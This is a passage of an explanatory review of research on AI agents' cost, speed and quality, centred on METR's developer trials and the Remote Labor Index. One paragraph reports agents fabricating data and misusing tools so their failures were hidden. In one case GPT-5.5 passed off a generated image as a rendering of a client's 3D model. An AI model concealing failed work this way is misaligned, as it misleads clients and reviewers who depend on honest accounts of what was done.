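| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $150 (assumed) | $521 | 1.21x |

The real costs are lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the budgets so that most attempts would finish before reaching them. But AI may succeed mostly on cheaper projects, which would reduce the saving. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but these made up only 1.2% of the total price. On the median project, priced at $200, a $150 attempt would save at most $50.

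Inference costs matter much more in this calculation than in GDPval, because an attempt costs up to $150 instead of 76 cents and freelancers earn less per hour than GDPval's professionals. Review matters less, because evaluators needed only 11 minutes per deliverable on average. A real client might need longer, since the evaluators had a finished human version to compare with.

The index has its own cost measure, which Mazeika and colleagues call "autoflation". It is how much the total price falls when each project is completed in the cheapest acceptable way. It leaves out the cost of failed attempts, so it describes a client who knows in advance which projects AI can complete. Under the table's assumptions, such a client would save 1.46x with Fable 5.2 instead of 1.21x. Real clients learn this only by experience, so their savings would probably fall between the two.

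### How agents and people do the same work

For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford recorded what people and AI agents did on their computers while working on the same tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents took 88% less time than the people and cost 90 to 96% less, but their work was of lower quality.

The recordings help explain both the speed and the errors. People mostly worked through the visual interfaces of their programs, looking and adjusting as they went, while the agents wrote code for nearly everything, even design. Writing a program that produces a slide is quick, but the agent may never look at the slide. OpenAI found a similar problem in GDPval, where GPT-5 turned its deliverables into images and inspected them in 15% of runs. Telling it to do so raised that share to 97% and its win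 rate by about 5 percentage points.

The agents also sometimes made up data or misused advanced tools in ways that hid what they had failed to do. These failures are expensive because a reviewer can't find them by glancing at the result. In one Remote Labor Index project, a client wanted a picture of a redesigned bathroom made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture that a client would have accepted if they looked at nothing else, but an image generator had made it, and the actual 3D model was crude and had no textures.

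The Center for AI Safety tested whether an AI judge could replace human evaluators. It adjusted the judge to match human evaluators on older models, then tried it on two newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators had passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models almost correctly, so it is useful for tracking progress, but a savings estimate based on its results would have used a success rate two to three times too high.

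### Adjusting for quality

Checking code with automated tests costs less than paying people to judge it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives an AI agent a real problem from an open-source project and counts it as solved if the agent's change passes the project's tests. But the projects' maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and avoids breaking other things.

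For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written changes, as The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports. After adjusting for disagreement among maintainers about what to accept, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. In an earlier study of 18 tasks from two open-source projects, METR (2025) found that agents often wrote working code that the projects could not use without more effort, because of missing tests, poor formatting or low general quality.

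For the programmer with the $400 task, an 80% success rate meant a 2.5x saving. If 80% of attempts pass the tests but the programmer accepts only half of those and throws the rejected code away, the success rate is 40%, the full task cost doubles to $320 and the saving falls to 1.25x. If the rejected code that passed the tests needs only an hour of repair, the full task cost is $200 and the saving is 2x. Repair time therefore matters as much as the number of rejections, and a pass rate doesn't measure it.

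METR does not interpret its result as a limit on what the agents can do, because they had only one attempt, while human developers can revise a rejected change after getting comments. The agents might have satisfied the maintainers with feedback, but the full task cost should include the time maintainers spend giving it.

More recent models still fall short of what at least one employer expects of its staff. Epoch AI tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard for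 an employee. The 65% is a share of the grading criteria, not the tasks, so it doesn't mean that Epoch could hand over two-thirds of its work. A report that meets two-thirds of the criteria may need only ten minutes of editing, or it may have an early mistake that makes the rest unusable.

### The cost of an hour of agent work

METR's best-known measurement of AI ability is the time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long skilled people need. METR has agents attempt a large collection of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time people took. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about two hours. This measurement doesn't account for the cost of the attempts, and a model could in principle reach a longer time horizon just because more money was spent on its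 attempts.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that more than 80% of successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what it would have cost to pay a person for the same task. This comparison leaves out review and failed runs. The paper also introduced the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. At that length, if failed runs cost as much as successful ones, a success that costs a tenth of the human price costs about a fifth with failures included, before review.

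In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Ord asked how the ratio of AI to human cost changes as time horizons get longer. Dividing the cost of a task at a model's time horizon by the length of the horizon gives an hourly rate to compare with a wage. If the cost per task stayed the same while the tasks got three times longer each year, the hourly rate would fall to a third each year. If the cost per task also tripled, the rate would stay the same, and AI would remain as competitive with people. If the cost rose faster, agents would be able to do longer tasks but would become less competitive at the longest ones. Ord found moderate evidence for the last case, with hourly costs at the limit of what agents can do rising exponentially.

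If growing budgets explain part of the rising time horizon, AI may become able to do a month-long project well before it's cheaper than a person. The trend could also slow when companies stop increasing their spending.

A later analysis of METR's data reached the opposite conclusion. It found that the ratio of AI cost to human cost at the 50% horizon had not increased from one leading model to the next, and that among tasks the models completed, the ratio was no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones. Even with AI spending on each task limited to 1/32 of the human cost, the analysis found that the time horizon doubled about every three months. For a person who costs $100 an hour, that limit is about $3 for each hour of human work.

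The test with a spending limit is the stronger evidence, because a limit should have slowed the trend considerably if growing budgets had driven it. It doesn't refute Ord's point that the most expensive attempts can approach or exceed human wages, since a company can choose to spend more on a task that agents can almost complete. For most tasks on which agents succeed, though, inference costs a small fraction of what a human would, and the cost of review and failure matters more.

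Outside software, tasks that take people longer may not be harder for AI. In the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates did not fall as human completion time increased, and if anything rose slightly. Agents could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but in minutes they finished some digital art that would take a person hours. An hourly rate calculated at the time horizon therefore makes sense for programming but can't be applied to other paid work.

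### From cheaper tasks to fewer paid hours

A machine that can do a task won't replace paid work if it costs more than the worker. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Price is less of an obstacle for AI that works on a computer, because inference is already much cheaper than wages for many tasks.

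Even when AI does make a task cheaper, people may not work fewer hours, because cheaper work can lead customers to buy more of it. Imagine a translation agency whose only cost is its translators' time. AI cuts the time per page by 20%, and the agency lowers its price by 20%. What happens to total hours depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly the quantity people buy responds to the price:

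new hours ÷ old hours = 0.8^(1 − elasticity)

With an elasticity of 1, customers order 25% more pages and total hours don't change. With an elasticity of 0.5, they order about 12% more and hours fall by about 11%. With an elasticity of 2, they order 56% more and the agency needs 25% more hours. The same saving per task can therefore reduce or increase employment. If the agency keeps its old price, customers have no reason to order more, and hours fall by 20%.

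In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard studied how AI chatbots affected workers' pay and hours. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024 about their chatbot use, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots should be useful, including software development, accounting, journalism and customer support. To separate the effect of AI from other differences between workers, they compared how pay and hours changed for users and non-users after chatbots appeared. They also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not.

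The study found no significant effect on pay or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and its confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, and only 3 to 7% of the productivity gains reached workers as higher pay. These figures imply a pay rise of 0.1 to 0.2%, which is too small for even this large study to detect. The result for hours is more informative, because the study would have detected a change if workers had taken the whole 3% as free time. Workers seem to have used the time for other work instead.

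The Danish workers used chatbots from 2023 and 2024, which could draft text but not carry out a project. The 3% saving from those tools is therefore a poor guide to the effects of an agent that completes four in ten freelance commissions. The study also compares workers who stayed employed in the same occupations, so it might not capture a firm's decision to hire fewer beginners.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) examines employment using records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations after late 2022. This estimate controls for shocks that hit whole firms, such as a fall in sales. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and pay hardly changed.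 The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI mainly does tasks for people rather than helping them.

This pattern fits the idea that firms save on labor by not hiring, rather than by cutting pay or hours. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could help with, not the time AI saved at each firm. Technology companies had also hired heavily in 2021 and cut back as interest rates rose, and controlling for firm-wide shocks would not remove that effect if they cut junior programmers first. The 13% is evidence that something changed for young workers in exposed jobs, but it is a weaker basis for calculating how many paid hours a given saving per task removes.

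## Why were experienced developers slower with AI in 2025?

Comparisons of AI and human costs usually rely on an estimate of how long a person would need. In the first half of 2025, Becker and colleagues instead measured how long experienced open-source developers took on work they were going to do anyway. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, although they thought it had saved them time. The slowdown was probably due partly to the AI tools of that period and partly to the developers knowing their projects unusually well.

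### Developers, tasks and tools

Becker and colleagues recruited developers through professional contacts, Reddit forums and emails to active contributors to popular projects. Fifty-one people filled in a survey, and 16 took part in the trial for $150 an hour. Most had been programming for over a decade. They had worked on their own project for five years on average and had made about 1,500 changes to it. The projects were about ten years old and contained 1.1 million lines of code on average. They included scikit-learn (a widely used machine learning library), GHC (the main compiler for the Haskell language) and jsdom (which imitates a web browser in JavaScript).

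Each developer listed bug fixes, new features and code improvements that the project needed, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and the tasks took two hours on average. They could use any tool on the AI tasks, and ordinary search engines but no generative AI on the others.

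The developers did most of their AI work in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and a coding agent. Becker and colleagues paid for subscriptions and trained each developer in a 30-minute call. The developers used the agent on 55% of the AI tasks and the chat on 48%. In the analyzed screen recordings, the developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 59% of the AI tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 23%.

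After each task, the developers reported how many minutes they had actively worked, both before submitting the change and after another developer had reviewed it. The measured time therefore includes the work needed for the project to accept the code, which takes longer than producing a first working version. It excludes time spent waiting for a reviewer. For 27 tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end of the study, the researchers filled in the average post-review time for the same group. They still found slowdowns of 14% and 23% when they instead used extreme assumptions about these tasks, favoring first one group and then the other.

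Self-reported times can be wrong, so the team also calculated the slowdown from the length of the screen recordings. It was 25%, compared with 24% from the developers' reports on the same tasks.

### From raw times to 19%

On average, the AI tasks took 34% longer than the others. But chance had given the AI group slightly harder tasks. The developers had estimated that those tasks would take 116 minutes by hand, compared with 106 minutes for the no-AI tasks. To correct for this, Becker and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the time of each task from several quantities at once:

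log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time the task took. AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. F is the developer's own estimate of the time without AI, which stands in for the task's difficulty. ε covers everything else that made the task quicker or slower. The data determine α, β and δ.

The logarithms express AI's effect as a percentage change in time, not a fixed number of minutes, which makes sense when some tasks take ten minutes and others a whole day. The time change is e^β − 1, so the estimate of +19% corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The AI tasks were about 9% harder by the developers' estimates, so a rough calculation gives a similar slowdown of 23% (1.34 ÷ 1.09 = 1.23). Developers often misjudge how long a task will take, but this can't produce a slowdown by itself, because they made every estimate before knowing whether they could use AI.

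The 95% interval runs from +2% to +39%, so the estimate is a little more than two standard errors from zero and narrowly passes the usual test for a real effect. A method that also accounts for chance in which developers took part gives a somewhat wider interval, which must therefore come close to zero or include it. This makes the evidence that AI slowed these developers moderate. There is much stronger evidence that it did not save them 20% of their time, because that figure is about five standard errors from the estimate.

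The developers and the outside experts all expected AI to save time:

| Who estimated | Time change | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | 1.32x |
| Developers, after the study | −20% | 1.25x |
| 34 economics experts | −39% | 1.64x |
| 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 1.61x |
| Measured result | +19% | 0.84x |

The experts had read a detailed description of the study design and the projects, and could earn up to $50 (in some cases $100) for an accurate forecast, but their forecasts were still less accurate than the developers'.

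METR (2025) later explained that it had considered leading with the gap between developers' beliefs and the measured result, because it thought this finding was more robust and more likely to hold elsewhere. It led with the slowdown because the trial had measured one, and because playing it down would have let METR's own expectations about AI shape the message. The result was awkward for METR, which had published research a few months earlier showing that AI agents could complete tasks that take people an hour or more.

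The developers had some idea of where AI would help. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on tasks where the developers expected AI to save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown grew as the expected savings shrank. The developers also predicted reasonably well which tasks would take long. Surveys and other trials help explain why they still misjudged AI's average effect.

### Where the time went

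The developers recorded their screens, and people with programming experience labeled 143 hours of video in steps of about ten seconds. Becker and colleagues removed recordings with technical faults, cheating or times that did not match the developers' reports, which left 84 hours from 74 tasks.

With AI, the developers spent smaller shares of their time writing code and reading or searching for information. They spent all the time this saved, and more, writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it, these two activities account for roughly 15 of the 119 minutes, not counting prompts and idle time.

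The recordings don't fully explain the slowdown because they are not a random sample. The team labeled short recordings first, so tasks that ran over because of a long struggle with an AI agent were more likely to be left out. Developers also often did not record small corrections after a review. Newman (2025), in *Not So Fast*, an article based partly on conversations with the researchers, notes that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from the labeled set. The 9% and 4% may therefore be too low for those tasks.

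Newman also corrected for the longer duration of the AI tasks, since the same share of a longer task is more minutes. After this correction, developers spent about as many minutes testing and debugging with AI as without it, and considerably more minutes idle. Newman suggests that waiting for the AI broke people's concentration. One developer told Becker and colleagues about using Twitter while waiting, but another never waited more than about 20 seconds.

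### Likely, unclear and unlikely causes

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown, using surveys, interviews, recordings and comparisons between groups of tasks. They warn that the trial was too small to test each cause properly, so their verdicts are informed judgments and less certain than the 19% slowdown itself.

| Verdict | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Likely (5) | Too much optimism about AI; developers who knew their project well; large and complex projects; unreliable AI output; unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked |
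| Unclear (10) | Using AI too much because of the experiment; untypical tasks; AI tasks growing in scope; the order in which developers did tasks; who agreed to take part; trading speed for ease; lower quality of first submissions; little skill with AI tools; waiting for the AI; not getting the best out of the models |
| Unlikely (6) | An unfamiliar code editor; cheating or not using AI; tasks that developers dropped; how developers measured time; the choice of statistical method; outdated models |

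Optimism helps explain the slowdown because using AI was optional. Developers who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped, and the average effect should then have been no worse than zero. They kept using it because they thought it helped.

The developers' familiarity with their projects is the cause with the most direct evidence. AI slowed them more on the kinds of tasks they rated themselves as experienced in, and on tasks for which they needed little documentation. One developer who had never used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes to a project, thought AI had saved three hours on a task involving them. Another, the dedicated maintainer of a specialized part of the code, thought no agent could do better there.

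The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor proposed. All of them said they had to modify the code they accepted, and 56% often made major changes to it. Three-quarters read every line. In a project with a million lines of code, the agent sometimes edited the wrong file or made unrelated changes that somebody had to find and remove. It also lacked information that nobody had written down, for example that an odd-looking line had to stay because older versions of the software depended on it.

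METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, on 18 tasks from this trial. Its code passed the project's own tests in 38% of attempts, but none of the 15 attempts that the researchers reviewed by hand was ready to use. Each had at least three of the five kinds of problem they looked for. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair even the code that passed the tests.

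The estimated repair time averaged 42 minutes across all 15 attempts, while the original developers had needed 78 minutes for the same kind of task. AI would therefore save time if instructions, waiting and review took less than 36 minutes. But the researchers estimated repair time by comparing the agent's code with the finished human solution. A developer without that solution must first find out what is wrong. The researchers also call their estimates very rough, so they are consistent with either a small gain or a small loss of time.

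These figures also help reconcile the slowdown with the time horizon of about an hour that METR had measured for the same model. A 38% success rate on 1.3-hour tasks is about what you would expect from a one-hour time horizon. The agent could write the core of the solution as often as expected, but the time horizon didn't measure the rest of the work.

Some of the causes that Becker and colleagues left open would make the slowdown less bad than it looks. One is that AI may have led developers to do more on each task. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI. But chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in six, and AI code can be longer without doing more. Developers who thought AI had expanded their tasks were also slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if extra work caused the delay.

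Working with AI may also be less tiring. Some developers said it took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. If AI lets people work longer or with less strain, it might be worth using even when tasks take 19% longer, but the trial measured only time.

The team found good evidence against the simplest technical explanations. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were 24% slower with it, so switching to Cursor from a familiar program can't have caused the whole effect. The labeled recordings showed AI use on only 3 of 54 no-AI tasks, and developers left AI unused on about 16% of the tasks where they could have used it. Both should make the measured slowdown smaller. Developers left 13 tasks unfinished, seven without AI and six with it, and the slowdown was 21% among those who finished everything.

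### Sixteen people, and one who got much faster

The trial had only sixteen developers, but it compared each developer's tasks with AI to the same developer's tasks without it, so differences in skill between developers largely cancel out. Burckhardt, who took part as a developer of the JavaScript scientific computing library stdlib, makes this point in *Using AI in the development of stdlib*. Burckhardt had estimated a speedup of 20 to 30% in the exit interview but accepts that the measured slowdown is real in the study's setting.

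The study compared each developer with themselves, but the team did not draw the 16 at random from any larger group, so they may not be typical of other developers. The main interval accounts for chance in the tasks, but not for how results might have differed with another 16 people. AI slowed down three-quarters of the participants. The Decoder identified one of the four who got faster as Quentin Anthony and reported a 38% drop in completion time, a 1.6x speedup. In an interview with the newsletter Engineering Enablement, Anthony, who trains AI models for a living, said that taking part had barely affected the usual way of working.

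Anthony credited his speedup partly to choosing carefully which work to give to the models, and thought others lost some of their time to distraction while waiting. He may be right, but a single developer's estimate rests on about ten tasks, and task times varied widely. The maintainer of jsdom, another participant, spent more than four hours on an AI task that should have taken half an hour, and six minutes on a no-AI task that should have taken twenty. With that much variation, one developer out of 16 would fairly often show a large speedup even if AI affected everyone in the same way.

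### Practice with Cursor

Critics of the trial argued that most of the developers were still learning to use Cursor. Only 44% had used it before, though 93% had used chatbots. In the critics' view, directing an agent in a code editor is a different skill from chatting with a model, and the trial measured the slowdown from learning it.

If inexperience were the main cause, the slowdown should have faded as the developers practiced. When Becker and colleagues excluded up to the first eight AI tasks from each developer, the slowdown stayed about the same. It also did not clearly change over the first 50 hours of experience with Cursor. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Burckhardt and the maintainer of jsdom both doubted that inexperience played a large part.

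Only two developers had more than 50 hours of experience, too few to show whether practice helps. AI made one of them about 25% faster, which many readers saw as a sign that practice pays off. AI slowed the other down, but that developer's experience was known to exceed 50 hours only after the paper appeared, when they reported having misstated it and said it was really more than 100 hours. Counting both, the effect is roughly zero, compared with the 19% slowdown in the main result.

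The trial can't rule out a weaker version of the objection, that developers need several hundred hours to become good at working with an agent, because almost nobody in it had that much practice. Becker and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that it is hard to test. People who rely on AI for that long may get worse at working without it, which would make AI look more helpful than it is.

How the developers approached the experiment may matter more than how long they had practiced. According to Newman, developers who said they used AI as they normally would did 70 of the tasks, those who said they were experimenting did 119, and those who said they used AI as much as possible did 57. The normal users lost less time than the other two groups, but they didn't gain any. Burckhardt admits to being overeager. In one case the agent went in circles on a rule for checking code style, and Burckhardt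 kept asking it to fix the error when starting again or writing the rule by hand would have been quicker.

### Projects the developers knew by heart

The trial may have been close to a worst case for AI because a developer with five years on a project needs little help finding the right file or understanding why the code looks as it does. Becker and colleagues list this familiarity among the likely causes of the slowdown. It limits where their result applies but does not challenge the result itself.

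Expertise also raises the success rate AI needs to break even. Counting only time, the programmer who spent 45 minutes on instructions and review for a four-hour task needed a success rate of about 19%. An expert who could do the same task in one hour would need 75% with the same 45 minutes of instructions and review. Reviewing AI code may also be faster in a familiar project, but review would have to speed up as much as coding to cancel this effect, and the developers in the trial read most of the AI's code line by line.

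In one project, AI saved Burckhardt a few minutes whenever a task needed the syntax of a command-line tool they rarely used. It helped much less with the last part of a task, such as handling unusual cases and following unwritten conventions. Burckhardt suggests that developers who let the agent write the first part also skip the steps that would normally give them the understanding they need for the last part.

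The trial's relevance to forecasts of automated AI research depends on how much of that research resembles maintaining an old project. Newman points out that the tools are better suited to some of the work in AI companies, such as writing code for a small training experiment. The trial is a better guide to the work these companies do on large systems that a few people know very well.

### Chosen tasks, hourly pay and a recorded screen

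The developers chose which tasks to submit, so the tasks may not have been typical of their work. This cannot have made the AI tasks harder than the others, since tasks were randomly assigned after the developers submitted them, but it could have made the measured slowdown too small or too large. Burckhardt thinks that developers who liked AI may have picked tasks that suited it, which would have hidden part of the slowdown. Another participant, a developer of the discussion site LessWrong, held back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI, and also left out large, open-ended new work, where AI might have saved more time. The limit of about two hours per task also favored smaller tasks, and developers told Becker and colleagues that their tasks were ordinary but smaller than usual.

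While recruiting, Becker and colleagues heard no concerns about giving up AI, but one developer said after the study that they would be unlikely to take part again because they did not want to work without it on half their tasks. This reluctance probably affected a few tasks and people in METR's first trial and became a serious problem in the second.

Developers paid $150 an hour have no financial reason to hurry, but hourly pay could cause a slowdown only if it made them waste more time on AI tasks than on the others. That is possible, since they could be paid while waiting for an agent, and the recordings showed somewhat more idle time with AI. However, the instructions asked developers to count only active time. Becker and colleagues considered paying a bonus per completed task instead, but decided against it because developers might then have split their work into smaller pieces or lowered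 their standards to finish sooner.

A more serious limitation is that the developers mostly watched the AI work. They could have worked on several tasks at once, and some did, but they had to record their screens and track the time for each task. Burckhardt calls this "supervision mode" and thinks it contributed to the slowdown, because the developer could do nothing else while the agent went in circles. After the study, Burckhardt began having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, work in the background during meetings and reviews of colleagues' code. The maintainer of jsdom also came to favor running many agents in parallel, so that it matters less if one gets stuck.

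The 19% slowdown describes developers working alongside a single AI assistant. It is weak evidence about developers who give AI agents five tasks in the morning and review the results after lunch, because a trial that counts a developer's minutes on one task at a time cannot properly measure the benefit of working on several at once.

### What the trial does not show

Becker and colleagues include a table of conclusions that readers should not draw from their result. They don't claim that AI slows down most software developers, because their 16 participants don't represent the profession, and they studied no other kind of work. They also don't claim that AI slowed every participant or task. They think people could get more out of the same models. Cursor typically used only a few thousand tokens at a time. Running many attempts and selecting the best, or adapting a model to a particular project,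 might have produced a speedup.

They also expected newer models to change the result, possibly soon, because agents could already write the core of many solutions. The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Newman notes that agents such as Claude Code were so new that none of the developers had adopted them. By February 2026, METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but selection effects in its second trial kept it from estimating by how much.

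## What have other trials and field studies found?

During 2025 many open-source developers switched to agents such as Claude Code, and in August METR started a second trial to see whether the slowdown had disappeared. AI now seemed to save time, but so many developers kept the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial that METR does not trust the estimate. Other researchers have compared people or whole companies before and after they got AI tools. These studies usually find larger gains, but mostly in the amount of code produced, and only part of the extra code has led to more software.

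### METR's second trial

The design was the same as before. Ten of the original 16 developers returned, and METR recruited 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, including smaller, newer and less mature ones. Together they contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories, where projects keep their code. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

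| Group | Time change | 95% interval | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero. The returning developers probably got faster with AI, because the change from +19% to −18% is a little over two standard errors, which is more than chance usually produces. But six of the original developers did not return, and they may have differed from the ten who did. The gap between returning and new developers is only about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

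Some posts soon presented the trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a post on a software practitioner's blog, objected that METR had not claimed this. The 18% comes from only ten of the 57 developers, and the public data show a reduction in time of about 6% for all 57 together.

### Tasks and people missing from the trial

METR distrusts its own estimate mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, even though the study paid $50 an hour and let them choose the tasks. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

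Suppose a developer has tasks that would take 100 hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% on 80 hours of this work and by 80% on the other 20. With AI, the work takes 72 + 4 = 76 hours, a saving of 24%. If the developer keeps the second group of tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

If q is the share of the no-AI hours that developers withhold, then:

true saving = (1 − q) × saving on submitted tasks + q × saving on withheld tasks

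The new developers saved 4% of their time on the tasks they submitted, but selection could have hidden a larger speedup. If they withheld a fifth of their work, and AI would have cut the time for that part by 80%, their true saving was about 19%. At the same 80% rate, they would have had to withhold about 60% of their work for AI to have halved their total time. METR thinks selection affected a minority of tasks and developers, so a moderate hidden speedup is much more plausible than a doubling of speed, at least for the people who took part.

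The calculation leaves out developers who refused to take part. Suppose AI saves participants 24% of their time on average, and would save 50% for the quarter of developers who refused. The average across all developers would be about 31%, but the trial's estimate would still be 10%. Those who refused are probably the heaviest users of AI, whom METR would most like to study.

However, some withheld tasks may not belong in the comparison. The developer who avoided tasks that took two hours with AI and twenty by hand might never have spent the twenty hours, in which case AI didn't replace 18 hours of labor. Some developers also told METR that once they had agents, they began choosing tasks that suited the agents' strengths.

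METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept working by hand. It thinks the lower pay contributed to the selection but that rising expectations of AI mattered more. Since pay and tools changed at the same time, the trial can't separate their effects.

Randomization did not fully prevent bias even among the submitted tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the no-AI tasks. If developers give up on the tasks that turn out hardest by hand, the remaining no-AI tasks take less time on average, and the study understates how much time AI saves. Some developers also reported that the quality of the finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote.

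Timing tasks also became difficult. Suppose an agent works on a bug for 40 minutes while the developer spends ten minutes instructing and checking it and the other 30 on an unrelated project. If fixing the bug by hand would have taken 40 minutes, a developer who reports ten minutes records a time change of −75%, and one who reports 40 records no change. METR considers this problem less severe than the selection problem, but it affects exactly the developers who use several agents at once.

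An outside analyst used METR's published data to look for differences between tasks and between developers. AI saved 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that it would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The largest estimate for any one developer was 25%. The analyst then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing from the data and that they resembled the high end of those observed, which raised the overall saving to about 20%. This is a deliberately generous guess. The analyst chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it gave a large difference, and did not estimate the uncertainty. The higher figure fits METR's suspicion that the missing tasks were the ones where AI helped most.

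### Trials with one set task

In the early trials, researchers chose the tasks, so participants could not withhold any. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked recruited developers to write an HTTP server, the program that answers requests from web browsers, in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Developers with GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly completed lines of code as people typed, took 55.8% less time than those without it, a multiplier of about 2.3x. This is the best-known early result. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sells Copilot.

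An HTTP server is close to an ideal task for AI because it is small, has many published examples, and can be written without understanding a large body of older code. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to ordinary work in *How much does AI impact development speed?* They gave 96 Google engineers a complex task of the kind the company's staff do, with or without three AI features. AI shortened the time significantly, and engineers who spent more hours a day on code were faster with it. The team warned against assuming that results from Google's internal tools in the summer of 2024 would hold for other tools or later years.

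Controlled experiments of this kind have found that developers finish tasks 21 to 56% faster with AI. None of them used the agents of 2026, and their results depend heavily on the tasks chosen, so an employer can't use them to work out how much time AI saves over a month of mixed work.

A short trial can also miss drawbacks that appear later. In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), 52 developers worked with a library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them, some with AI and some without. Those with AI understood the library less well afterwards, except when they had asked the AI for explanations instead of having it do the work. Developers will need that understanding if they later review an agent's use of the library, but a trial that measures only the time taken to produce working code doesn't capture its loss.

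### Giving some people access

Researchers can also avoid the problem of withheld tasks by randomizing people. They give the tool to one group and not the other, then count what both groups produce in their normal jobs. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three such trials of Copilot, at Microsoft (1,746 developers), the consulting firm Accenture (320) and an unnamed electronics manufacturer (3,054). The trials ran between September 2022 and the end of 2023.

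Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests per week. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. A pull request is a package of changes that a developer proposes for a project, which other people review and, if they approve, merge into the main code. Most of the field studies also count pull requests.

The 26% applies to people who used Copilot, not to everyone who could have. At Microsoft only 8.5% of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks, and reminder emails later raised the share to 42.5%. To correct for this, the researchers in effect divided one difference by another:

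effect on users = difference in output between the groups ÷ difference in the share using the tool

Suppose the group with access to Copilot produces 10% more than the group without it. If 40% of the first group and nobody in the second uses Copilot, the effect on users is 25% (10% divided by 0.4). This calculation assumes that access affects output only through use of Copilot. Dividing by 0.4 also makes any chance difference between the groups two and a half times as large.

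The estimates were noisy even with nearly 5,000 developers, because pull requests are rare. Developers completed at least one in only 37% of weeks at Microsoft and 13% at Accenture. Results differed for other measures. Commits, the smaller changes that developers save as they go, rose by 14% with a standard error of 10 points, while the number of times developers compiled their code rose by 38%. Less experienced developers used Copilot more and gained more from it.

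Microsoft ended its trial early, in April 2023, because developers without Copilot had heard about AI coding tools and wanted access. METR had the same problem three years later, but it was much more severe.

The newest randomized trial, Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (December 2026), studied researchers instead of programmers. It gave 400 social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents two months of Claude Code. After six months, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

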